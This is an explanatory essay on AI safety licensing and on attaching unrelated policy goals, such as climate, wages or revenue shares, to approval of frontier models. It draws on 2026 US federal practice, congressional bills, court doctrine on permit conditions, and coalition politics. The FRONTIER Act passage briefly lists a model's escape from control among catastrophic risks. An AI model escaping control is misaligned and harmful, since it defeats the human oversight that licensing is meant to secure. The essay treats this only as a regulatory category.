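# Attaching unrelated policy goals to AI safety licensing and its costs

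## Approval before release and where AI stands

A license is official permission that a firm needs to legally release a product or carry on an activity. Governments license medicines, nuclear reactors and radio transmitters, usually because a mistake is hard to undo once the product is in use. In recent years some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed licensing the most capable AI systems as well. Before the public could use a system, its developer would have to show that it is acceptably safe, and an official would have to agree.

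An official who can refuse a license can also grant it with conditions, which are things an applicant must do or promise in order to get or keep the license. Many conditions concern safety, such as a further test or better protection against theft of the model. But a government may also want clean electricity for data centers, union labor on the building sites, a local co-owner or a share of the revenue, and it is tempting to ask for these when a developer needs permission. A condition is unrelated if it would not reduce the hazard for which the government requires the license. Bundling means making one approval depend on both safety requirements and unrelated conditions.

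Supporters of bundling think it is fair for companies that need the public's permission to give the public something in return. Critics expect it to slow reviews, drive developers away from the regulator, and make it unclear whether an approval means the regulator judged a system safe. Few governments license AI systems, so much of the evidence comes from telecoms, nuclear power, research agreements, crops and export licenses, none of which is a perfect comparison.

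### A license and its neighbors

Governments have several other ways to make a firm do something. They are easiest to tell apart by what the firm loses if it declines.

| Instrument | What the firm must do | If the firm declines |
|---|---|---|
| License | Get permission before release | It may not lawfully release the product |
| Reporting duty | Tell officials or the public about the product or its accidents | It can still release, and risks a fine |
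| Product standard | Build the product to a set specification, often checking the result itself | It can still start selling, and risks a fine, a recall or a lawsuit |
| Subsidy with strings | Meet terms in return for public money | It goes without the money |
| Procurement contract | Meet terms in return for the government's business | It loses one customer |

The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on U.S. federal construction projects to pay at least the locally prevailing wage. A builder who dislikes the rule can work for private clients instead. If a city put the same rule into every building permit, the builder would have to accept it or stop building there.

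These instruments overlap. A standard becomes a license once an official has to certify the product before sale, and a contract comes close to being a license when the government is nearly the only buyer. Under de facto licensing, which matters a good deal for AI, no law requires approval but developers wait for the government's consent anyway.

### Where the leverage comes from

Suppose a developer has a finished model that would earn V if approved immediately. The developer's outside option, such as launching in another country instead of seeking approval, is worth W. Officials ask for a condition that would cost the developer K. If the developer refuses and argues, the review runs T days longer, each day of delay costs c, and the application fails with probability p.

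Agreeing is worth V − K. Arguing is worth (1 − p)V + pW − cT. The developer therefore does better to agree than to argue whenever

K < p(V − W) + cT

so long as K is also smaller than V − W, because above that price it does better to walk away.

Suppose a day of delay costs $5 million and an argument lasts 60 days. A developer that is certain to win (p = 0) should still pay up to $300 million to avoid the argument. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of refusal, and the model is worth $2 billion more with approval than without, the figure rises to $500 million.

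The formula does not include how dangerous the model is. An official can extract a promise about solar power as easily as a fix to a dangerous flaw, and can do so from the developer of a safe model as easily as from the developer of a risky one, because the applicant agrees in order to end the delay. AI developers are likely to be good targets, since a lead over rivals may last only months and a day lost early is expensive. A developer can go to court, but a lawsuit usually makes T longer. A binding deadline for the official's answer reduces the official's leverage by shortening T.

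The sum is a simplification. A developer that will seek approval for another model next year may give in sooner to keep officials friendly, or hold out longer to avoid encouraging more demands.

### Where a condition can enter

The statute itself is the most visible place where unrelated policy goals can be admitted or excluded. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, limits "catastrophic risk" to a few kinds of event, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from control. The event must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. This definition excludes wages and data centers' carbon emissions. Under the bill, however, safety work is adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh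 its catastrophic risk. The sponsors may well have meant the benefits of using the model, but an official could cite the word "benefits" to count local jobs as well.

The July text would then have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write rules supplying most of the detail within 180 days, under the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a draft and taking comments. One list of required rules ends with any others "reasonably necessary" to run that part of the scheme. Clauses like this are common and leave room for conditions the legislature never debated, though the public does get to see the draft.

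An official can also attach a condition to the approval of one company's model without requiring rivals to accept the same terms. The applicant is best placed to challenge the condition in court, but has little reason to sue after receiving the permission it wanted.

Informal talks before a decision leave the least evidence. An official mentions what would be helpful, and the company includes it in its application as a voluntary promise. Something similar happened in June 2026, when OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI described showing the government its plans and then, at the government's request, starting with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". Limiting early access to a powerful model is clearly related to safety,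 but officials could use the same kind of informal request to influence where a company builds its next data center.

### Federal practice in the United States

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before federal policymakers grew more worried about overregulation.

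In the spring of 2026, the government relied on voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, examines models that the leading developers choose to share with it. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release, and the White House began to consider a review system. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the president could impose one. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defense, but they found nothing in it that clearly covers forcing a developer to disclose a model.

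They proposed a voluntary test two or three weeks before general release. They argued that developers had reasons to agree, since no company wants headlines saying it bypassed a federal test just before a wave of cyberattacks, and cooperation might prevent a mandatory system. The argument is sensible, but a developer that cooperates to avoid compulsion is already responding to the government's leverage.

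On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which led to a voluntary framework for testing before release. By its own terms, the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. OpenAI began a limited preview two weeks after that. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". On July 8, twelve days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release.

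By late July the framework was close to final, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions still open, including the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has been allowed to read it.

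The Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system. (Conner wrote its article too, so the two pieces count as one source.) The label seems right for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had a launch ready, the government asked it to hold back, and OpenAI waited for a signal from officials before releasing the model broadly. It is harder to tell how well the label fits other developers. One public case cannot show that they all wait, and the reasons Ball and Frazier give for cooperating would hold even without a threat. Still, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), journalists who follow the subject closely, read the situation the same way. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, they write that a new bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

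By contrast, the accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 is a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CBS News' headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, suggests that the accord has little legal force. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early December, Hashim and colleagues report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A requirement to hire an auditor does not in itself require developers to get the auditor's consent before release.

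### The bills in Congress

Several bills would give federal oversight a legal basis, but none has become law. They differ in how closely they resemble a licensing requirement.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill places more duties on larger developers. A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. An independent verification organization would also assess "very large" developers, which are those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same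 period.

The July text would license these verifiers, not models. The Commerce Department would license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The department would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had verified later proved not safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be strict. Trahan has since proposed a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues describe it as giving the government power to block dangerous models while setting no binding federal safety standards.

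Blocking powers have spread quickly through the other drafts. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a power, along with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft Anthropic circulated in October would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

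The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan House proposal whose sponsors published an outline on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs spoke of "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The later discussion draft goes well beyond emergencies. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. These are wide powers to set terms, but the terms Hashim and colleagues describe all concern safety. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

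The MONITOR Act is the closest to a license in the strict sense. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

Senator Mark Warner's bill centers on a 45-day period of government access to a model. Access alone gives officials no veto, but if the developer has to delay release during that period, the wait would cost $225 million at a hypothetical $5 million a day. How much officials could ask for in exchange for a shorter wait depends on whether they may shorten or extend the period. If the law fixes it at 45 days for every developer, they have little to bargain with.

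### Duties without prior approval

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. A developer that breaks these laws risks a penalty, but it does not need state approval before a launch, so it has no reason to make concessions to get approval sooner.

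The European Union's AI Act also relies mainly on duties. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, and the makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce the large-scale risks they find and report serious incidents. The EU has no general approval step for models, whereas China requires providers of public generative AI services to register before launch. After a model's release, the European Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the company if it doesn't comply. The closest the Act comes to prior approval is the conformity assessment for listed high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Once those rules apply, providers will have to complete the assessment before putting a system on the market, usually by checking it themselves but sometimes through an outside body.

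None of these accounts of AI oversight in the United States and the EU reports a climate or labor condition on a model's release, or a local-content requirement (a rule that a set share of a product's parts, work or investment must come from the country granting approval). Neither jurisdiction has a general license for AI models, so there is formally little for such a condition to attach to.

The informal American system is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress had every reason to list improper demands, but its example is hypothetical. It warns that officials might secretly dictate what a model may say as a condition of its release. At the September signing, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers and promised that the companies would be good for the places where they build. The Straits Times reports this as a promise, not a condition for releasing any model. But the August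 framework remains secret, and if officials have asked for something unrelated to safety, they most likely did so in conversation.

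## When a condition is unrelated to safety

A condition is unrelated to safety if meeting it does not lower the hazard that justifies the license. The comparison is between releasing a product after meeting the condition and releasing the same product without meeting it.

The comparison has to assume that the model is released with or without the condition. Any expensive requirement makes some developers give up, and an unreleased model harms nobody. If discouraging releases were enough to make a condition related to safety, a required $1 billion payment to the treasury would count as a safety measure.

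A condition also needs more than a plausible link to safety. An official could argue that union electricians wire data centers more carefully, that careful wiring prevents outages, and that fewer outages keep safety monitoring running. Even if each step is true, the official should be able to show roughly how much the condition reduces the hazard and why a direct rule on backup power would not work as well.

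A license might be intended to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Officials could require the developer to test the model on questions about dangerous laboratory work and fix the problems they find, which reduces the hazard directly. They could also require the developer to keep the model from making children emotionally dependent on it. That harm also comes from the model, but a model that avoids it can be just as useful to a weapon maker. Or they could require the developer to open an office in a poor region. The model did not cause the region's poverty, and officials can demand the office only because the developer needs their approval.

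Under the test, the child-protection rule and the office requirement are both unrelated conditions, but they deserve different treatment. A legislature that worries about children can add harm to children to the purposes of the license, which makes the rule related. It can't sensibly do the same for the office requirement, because the model doesn't cause the region's poverty.

Whether a condition is unrelated also depends on the license. A promise to use less water is unrelated to a license to release a model, but related to a permit to take water from a river.

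A government can pursue all these goals without bundling them. A legislative package might require licenses for AI models in one part and set wages on data-center building sites in another. A developer that underpaid its builders would face a fine under the wage rules but keep its model license. If the wage rules were a condition of the license, the developer could lose the license or never get it.

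### What the legislature has authorized

Courts have often had to decide how far a regulator may go beyond its main job. In 1972, the NAACP and other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, which regulated electricity and gas companies, to require equal employment opportunity at those companies. Their proposed rule would have made the companies adopt affirmative action programs and allowed workers to complain directly to the commission. The commission refused because it saw too little connection between hiring and its economic regulation. The groups replied that the commission's statutes referred to the "public interest", which included ending discrimination.

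In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that the phrase "public interest" is "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" and takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute, in this case mainly plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission did have to consider discrimination where it raised customers' bills. For example, a company that owes back pay after losing a discrimination case pays twice for the same work, and the commission should keep the extra cost out of the company's rates. Justice Powell added that vaguer costs, such as the inefficiency of demoralized workers, were too speculative, and that litigating them would delay rate cases.

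The ruling concerns what Congress had authorized, and the Court thought Congress clearly could have told the commission to fight discrimination. The Court also noted that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could justify its employment rules for broadcasters because the FCC had to make sure that programs reflected the tastes and views of minority groups. A hiring condition that is related to a broadcasting license can therefore be unrelated to a gas company's license.

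Courts sometimes read a regulator's powers more broadly. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FCC's powers went beyond the technical side of radio, and upheld rules denying licenses to stations with certain restrictive network contracts. In *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC* (1973), the Court held that the Federal Power Commission generally had to consider effects on competition before it let a utility issue securities. An AI regulator with a mandate to serve the "public interest" would have some room to pursue other goals, but how much would be unclear until someone challenged it in court.

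Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 lets the authorities approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release benefits society and is likely to promote sustainable development, so they could refuse a seed company's crop even if the company showed it was safe. An annex to the rules on impact assessment breaks the criteria of social benefit and sustainable development into questions, such as whether people need the product, whether a better alternative exists, and whether production would create jobs in Norway, especially in rural areas.

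When a legislature gives a license several purposes, a condition can be lawful but unrelated to the hazard. A Norwegian official who asks about rural jobs when reviewing a genetically modified plant is following the law, but a promise of jobs would not make the plant less likely to crossbreed with its wild relatives. The Norwegian criteria also differ from most bundling, because the authorities weigh the effects of the organism and its production rather than asking the applicant to build a factory in return for approval.

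### How close the connection must be

A regulator with broad powers may still have to show that a particular demand is related to its reason for requiring permission. American courts have developed this idea mostly in disputes over building permits.

James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a run-down beach bungalow in California with a three-bedroom house. The state's Coastal Commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their beach, which lay between two public ones. It argued that the new house would block the view of the ocean and so discourage people from visiting the shore. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the condition by five votes to four, because letting people who are already on the beach walk further along it doesn't improve the view from the road.

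The Court assumed that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the view. If so, the commission could also have limited the height of the house, or even required a public viewing spot on the Nollans' land, because those conditions serve the same purpose as a refusal. Without this "essential nexus" between condition and purpose, Justice Scalia wrote, the permit resembles a law that forbids shouting fire in a crowded theater but exempts anyone who gives the state $100.

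Scalia predicted in a footnote that regulators who can trade restrictions away will adopt strict ones and then waive them for other benefits. He expected this to leave the public with less protection than milder rules without exceptions would give it. The AI equivalent would be an onerous testing rule that officials keep so that they can waive it for a developer with a generous investment plan.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority demanded far too exact a match between the condition and the harm. He argued that the house added to the buildings closing off the coast, and that a public right to walk along the sand was a reasonable way to make up for it. His worry also applies to AI, because evidence about which safeguards reduce which risks is often thin, and a strict court could strike down sensible conditions along with opportunistic ones.

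A condition can also have the right purpose and ask too much. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing and electrical supply store in Tigard, Oregon, and pave a parking lot near a creek that flooded. The city asked for about a tenth of her land, for a public greenway along the creek and a path for pedestrians and cyclists. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court accepted that these demands had a nexus to the project, since paving increases runoff and a larger store attracts more traffic. But it also required the city to show "rough proportionality" between the demands and the project's effects. The city had not explained why flood control needed a greenway open to the public, and it had found only that the path could offset some of the extra traffic. Under the same rule, an AI regulator would have to show that a costly safeguard is roughly proportional to the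 risk of the particular model, not just that it might help.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) closed two loopholes in these rules. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of a largely wet property in Florida and offered to protect the remaining 11 or so acres from development. The water district wanted him either to shrink the project to one acre or to pay for improvements to district-owned land several miles away. When he refused, it denied the permit. The Court held that the rules apply even though the district had taken nothing, and that they cover demands for money as well as land. It observed that applicants are easy to coerce because a permit is often worth far more than the property the government wants.

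The next case concerned rules that a legislature sets for everyone. El Dorado County in California required George Sheetz to pay $23,420 toward road improvements before he could put a small prefabricated house on his land. The county took the fee from a schedule that didn't account for the traffic his house would cause. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), all nine justices held that legislatures, like officials, must respect the limits on permit conditions. They left open whether a fee on a whole class of properties must match the effects of development as closely as a demand on one owner.

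Sheetz's victory did not overturn the fee. In July 2025 a California appeals court held that credible data and a reasonable formula were enough and that the county did not need a separate finding for each parcel, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger (2025). Hodges (2026) writes in *Sheetz after Sheetz* that California's highest court then removed the decision's value as precedent, and that the U.S. Supreme Court declined a second appeal. Hodges writes for the group that represented Sheetz and is openly disappointed. Whether each parcel needs its own finding remains unsettled, and the answer would matter for a levy on every licensed AI model, since such a levy would look much like the county's fee schedule.

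However, an AI developer could not simply rely on these cases, because they protect landowners from losing property without payment. In *Nollan*, the Court contrasted the right to build on one's own land with a "valuable Government benefit", such as registering an insecticide. It had earlier allowed the government to use and disclose trade secrets that companies submitted to get such a registration. A license to release a model looks closer to the insecticide registration than to the Nollans' permit. A promise to buy solar power also does not give the government any particular piece of property. The cases are a good guide for drafting an AI law, but courts may well not apply their rules to a regulator if the law itself omits them.

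English planning law has a similar rule, though it doesn't rest on a constitutional property right. In *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), a company had permission to store synthetic rubber in two old aircraft hangars for ten years, on condition that it then remove them. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld a minister's decision that the condition was invalid. Clearing hangars from the countryside was a respectable planning aim, but it had nothing to do with storing rubber, and the permission only changed how the company used existing buildings. Under what lawyers now call the Newbury test, a condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly and reasonably to the development in question, and not be so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it.

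English judges have since extended this reasoning to gifts. The developer of a wind turbine in Gloucestershire promised 4% of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council counted the promise in the project's favor. In *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that the council should have ignored the promise, because the money was for general community benefit and had no real connection with the use of the land. The same problem would arise if a company volunteered a share of its AI revenue shortly before a licensing decision. Parliament could still pass a statute allowing such payments, and English courts would have to follow it.

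In Germany, section 36 of the Administrative Procedure Act limits the conditions that officials may attach to a license across most of federal administration. If the law entitles everyone who meets its requirements to a license, officials may add a condition only where a statute permits it or where the condition ensures that the applicant meets those requirements. Officials who have discretion over whether to grant a license may add conditions more freely, but a condition must not work against the purpose of the license.

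Under section 56, an applicant may promise something by contract in return for an official act only if the promise serves a purpose named in the contract and helps the authority carry out its public tasks. The promise must also be reasonable in the circumstances and have a factual connection with what the authority gives in return. German lawyers call this the ban on improper coupling. An applicant who is entitled to a license cannot promise more by contract than officials could have demanded under section 36. A contract that breaks the ban is void.

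The German approach is useful against informal bargaining because the applicant's consent does not make the deal lawful. But applying it requires deciding whether an AI developer is entitled to a license at all. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of AI licensing in the United States, advise regulators to make clear what entitlement a lab has to develop a model and when it begins. A more specific German statute could also override the general rule.

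### The data-center moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, is not an example of bundling, though it is easy to mistake for one. It would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress enacts a long list of protections.

The findings in Section 2 of the bill impose no duties, but they describe the dangers of AI broadly. They include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, Dario Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and the electricity use of a Meta data center in Louisiana.

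Section 3(a) covers any facility used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Section 3(b) would halt new and ongoing construction and upgrades of these facilities until one or more new laws ensure everything in the table below and expressly end the halt. Some items would do nothing about a dangerous model but would do much to address the harms of a data center, so the table sorts items by their effect on each.

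| What the new laws must ensure | Does it make a released model less dangerous? | Does it reduce a harm of the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review and approval of AI products before release | Yes, if the review is competent | No |
| Policies to prevent job losses from AI | Only if the law counts job losses as a danger | No |
| A share of AI companies' wealth for the public | No | No |
| No rise in consumers' utility bills | No | Yes |
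| No worsening of climate change or other environmental harm | No | Yes |
| Local power to approve or reject a site | No | Often, since residents can refuse a harmful site |
| No government subsidies | No | No |
| Union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships | No | Very little |

Under the bill, the halt would end only when all the demands were met. Passing only a strict law on model approval would not lift it, nor would passing only strict climate and labor laws. But the bill puts this pressure on Congress, not on individual applicants. A company that offered to pay union wages and run its site on wind power would still have to stop building, because no applicant can satisfy the list alone. The laws that ended the halt could be an ordinary legislative package, with one agency approving models and another enforcing wages. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting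 any of the demands, since one Congress cannot bind the next.

The bill does not itself set license conditions for AI models, but it describes the future approval system broadly. Federal reviewers would have to check that a product works, is safe, and poses no threat to "the health and well-being of working families", to people's privacy or civil rights, or to humanity's future. If Congress copied those words into a licensing law, a regulator could easily connect job losses to a model's license. Under *NAACP v. FPC*, a court would look to the law's purposes, and protecting working families would be among them.

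Section 3(c) comes closer to an ordinary permit condition. The Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. To obtain and verify the information, the secretary could make future permits depend on compliance with the section. A company that concealed its wage data might then fail to get a permit. However, the bill does not specify which permits, and state and local authorities issue many of the permits for data centers.

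Section 4 comes closest to bundling. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. A country with excellent AI safety rules but weak unions could be cut off. The ban would begin on the day of enactment, before the United States had passed the laws itself, when few if any countries would qualify. *Section by Section*, a plain-language summary of the bill, refers to "advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the bill's definition also includes ordinary computers, networking equipment and storage systems if they are for one of these uses.

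### Conditions that are hard to sort

A rule that developers must keep model weights in the country is one of the harder conditions to classify. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards. If the license exists partly to prevent theft, a requirement to store them securely is related to its purpose. Requiring storage in the country adds a real safety benefit, because officials can more easily inspect a site at home and order it to shut down. But if they would reject a site in an allied country that is equally secure and open to inspection, they are probably after the investment. Domestic hosting does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

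Whether an energy disclosure rule is related to safety depends on what developers must disclose and to whom. Publishing a company's annual emissions may help climate policy, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. A confidential record of the power used in each large training run could help a regulator notice a powerful model that the developer had not declared. Officials could call both rules "energy reporting", so a condition's name is a poor guide to whether it is related to safety.

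Job losses are a serious harm caused by the product itself. Whether a plan to deal with them is related to the license depends on the purpose of the licensing law. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out job losses, so such a plan would be unrelated to a license with that Act's purpose. If a legislature did include job losses in its definition, the regulator would still need evidence that the plan saves jobs or helps the people who lose them. A plan that only promises retraining would be open to the same objection as the bicycle path in *Dolan*.

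A copyright condition might require a developer to list the works in a model's training data. The list could help a safety reviewer, because it could reveal that the developer included dangerous biological material. Requiring the developer to pay authors for those works would not reduce the danger. Authors may well have a good claim, but they can bring it in court. Chief Justice Burger made a similar point in *NAACP v. FPC*, where the employment rule would have added a second layer of regulation to a subject that another agency already regulated.

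Political neutrality is the most delicate condition. Suppose a license exists partly to prevent mass manipulation. A rule against secretly steering users toward a candidate would reduce that hazard, but a rule that answers must be "neutral" is much vaguer, and an official would have to decide which answers about taxes or abortion lean too far. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects what people create with language models, though probably not the models' weights. If they are right, a neutrality condition could be open to constitutional challenge however closely it relates to the hazard. The American rule against unconstitutional conditions may apply better here than it does to clean energy, because the government would be asking for control over protected speech.

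### When people disagree about what safety means

The relatedness test seems to depend on a shared understanding of what an AI license is for, and many people do not accept that it is mainly for preventing weapons attacks or loss of control over AI. Someone who thinks the gravest danger of AI is mass unemployment, or discrimination by software that screens job applicants, could fairly object to defining those concerns as "unrelated".

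Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) give this objection some support in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They find little consensus on which harms AI regulation can and should address, and they find that proposed rules often fit their targets badly. The requirements of a "safety" license may therefore not make anyone safer. A test that compares conditions with the hazard won't reliably identify the unrelated ones if the account of the hazard is vague or mistaken.

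The legislature still chooses the hazard, and it may choose unemployment. The test rules out treating a condition as a safety measure when the condition does nothing about that hazard. Broad purposes also have drawbacks. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation meant to achieve safety, accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias all at once fails to account for conflicts among those goals. A regulator with ten purposes has to trade them off in every decision, and can justify almost any demand under one of them. Some legislatures prevent this with a closed list of the conditions a regulator may attach.

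A legislature could still make any condition related by definition. It could declare that concentrated wealth is a danger of AI and then require a share of revenue from every applicant. The reasoning in *Nollan* suggests testing how serious such a declaration is by asking whether the government would refuse a license on that ground alone. Norway's law passes this test because the authorities there can reject a safe crop that doesn't benefit society. To pass, a legislature worried about wealth would have to let its regulator block a harmless medical model because the owners were too rich. If it would never do that, the revenue share is a tax that the government collects through the licensing office.

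## The case for attaching other goals

A tax could be good policy even if a government collects it through its licensing office. People who want to attach other goals to AI approval argue that doing so builds political support, uses the government's bargaining power and is fair. These arguments can hold even if an added requirement, such as building a wind farm, does nothing to make a model safer. But several of them justify less than they first seem to, because a reason to pass policies in the same legislative package is often not a reason to make them conditions of AI approval.

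### Finding enough allies

The political argument is that few people worry mainly about catastrophic risks from AI, while the companies that would need licenses are rich and can lobby against the law. Unions, climate groups and towns near data centers have members and votes, but they have little reason to support model testing unless the law also gives them something. If only a broad law can pass, supporters of licensing have to accept the extra provisions to get any licensing at all.

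The first step in the argument is fairly secure. Even Anton Leicht, who opposes this kind of alliance in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, grants that public support for AI regulation does not come mainly from arguments about misuse or loss of control. A successful movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and inequality.

Such an alliance already exists on paper. In March 2026 a group of organizations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles. Its backers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders and safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Obama's national security adviser, both endorsed it. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes several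 drafting workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans. Hardin works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme AI risks and backs the Declaration. Safety advocates got a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public accepts it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, while their allies got principles on shared prosperity, monopolies, children and family life.

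The signatures show that these groups will endorse each other's goals in public, which requires them to give up little. The Declaration has no principle on energy or climate, and none that makes a model's approval depend on shared prosperity. It only lists the goals side by side, as a legislative package would.

In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that accompanies the Declaration, 69% favored prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, nearly as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. If those figures are right, the safety provisions are popular without the allies, who instead contribute organization, such as members who call their senators and staff who know how to get a bill passed. But agreeing with a principle in an online survey is easy, and the poll doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over it.

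Senator Sanders' data-center moratorium bill offers something to more people by also addressing climate, utility bills and union jobs. According to his *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), more than 100 communities had already enacted their own moratoriums and 12 states were considering one. Opposition to local data centers has since risen, from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July. These opponents are natural allies for the bill's sponsors, though they may have no view on whether federal officials should test AI models. Congress has not passed the bill.

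Labor is also divided. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides of the fight over data centers. Construction workers earn their living from the sites, and the moratorium bill would stop the work first and secure union jobs on it later. Requiring developers to use union labor would instead give the building trades a reason to want approvals granted, but a screenwriter who fears replacement by the model may want the same approvals refused. No single condition will win over both groups, though a legislator can offer each of them something.

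Leicht's main objection is that safety advocates would lose control of the alliance. People join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they often treat a change of demands as betrayal. AI safety policy has to change often because the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone could count deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk. Leicht therefore expects easier causes to take over until the movement becomes an "everything bagel of populist commitments". A politician could then satisfy it with a popular rule that does not improve safety.

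This is a bigger problem for a slogan than for a statute, because a legislature can set a goal and have experts revisit the details. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update that definition, although any change still requires the legislature to act.

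Leicht also warns that politicians discount support that looks manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which he attributes to opposition they believed was grassroots. The Future of Life Institute has since begun an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which opponents can cite as evidence that support is manufactured. Leicht would prefer separate groups to campaign on their own narrow issues, as the youth organization Encode did on child sexual abuse material. Several such groups could still back one law with several parts without having to campaign for each other's demands.

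In *Conflationary Alliances*, AI researcher Andrew Critch warns that some alliances form because their members use the same word for different things. People can fight together for "justice" while disagreeing about what it is, and Critch thinks "safety" may work the same way. Defining the word could split the alliance, so its members have a reason not to define it.

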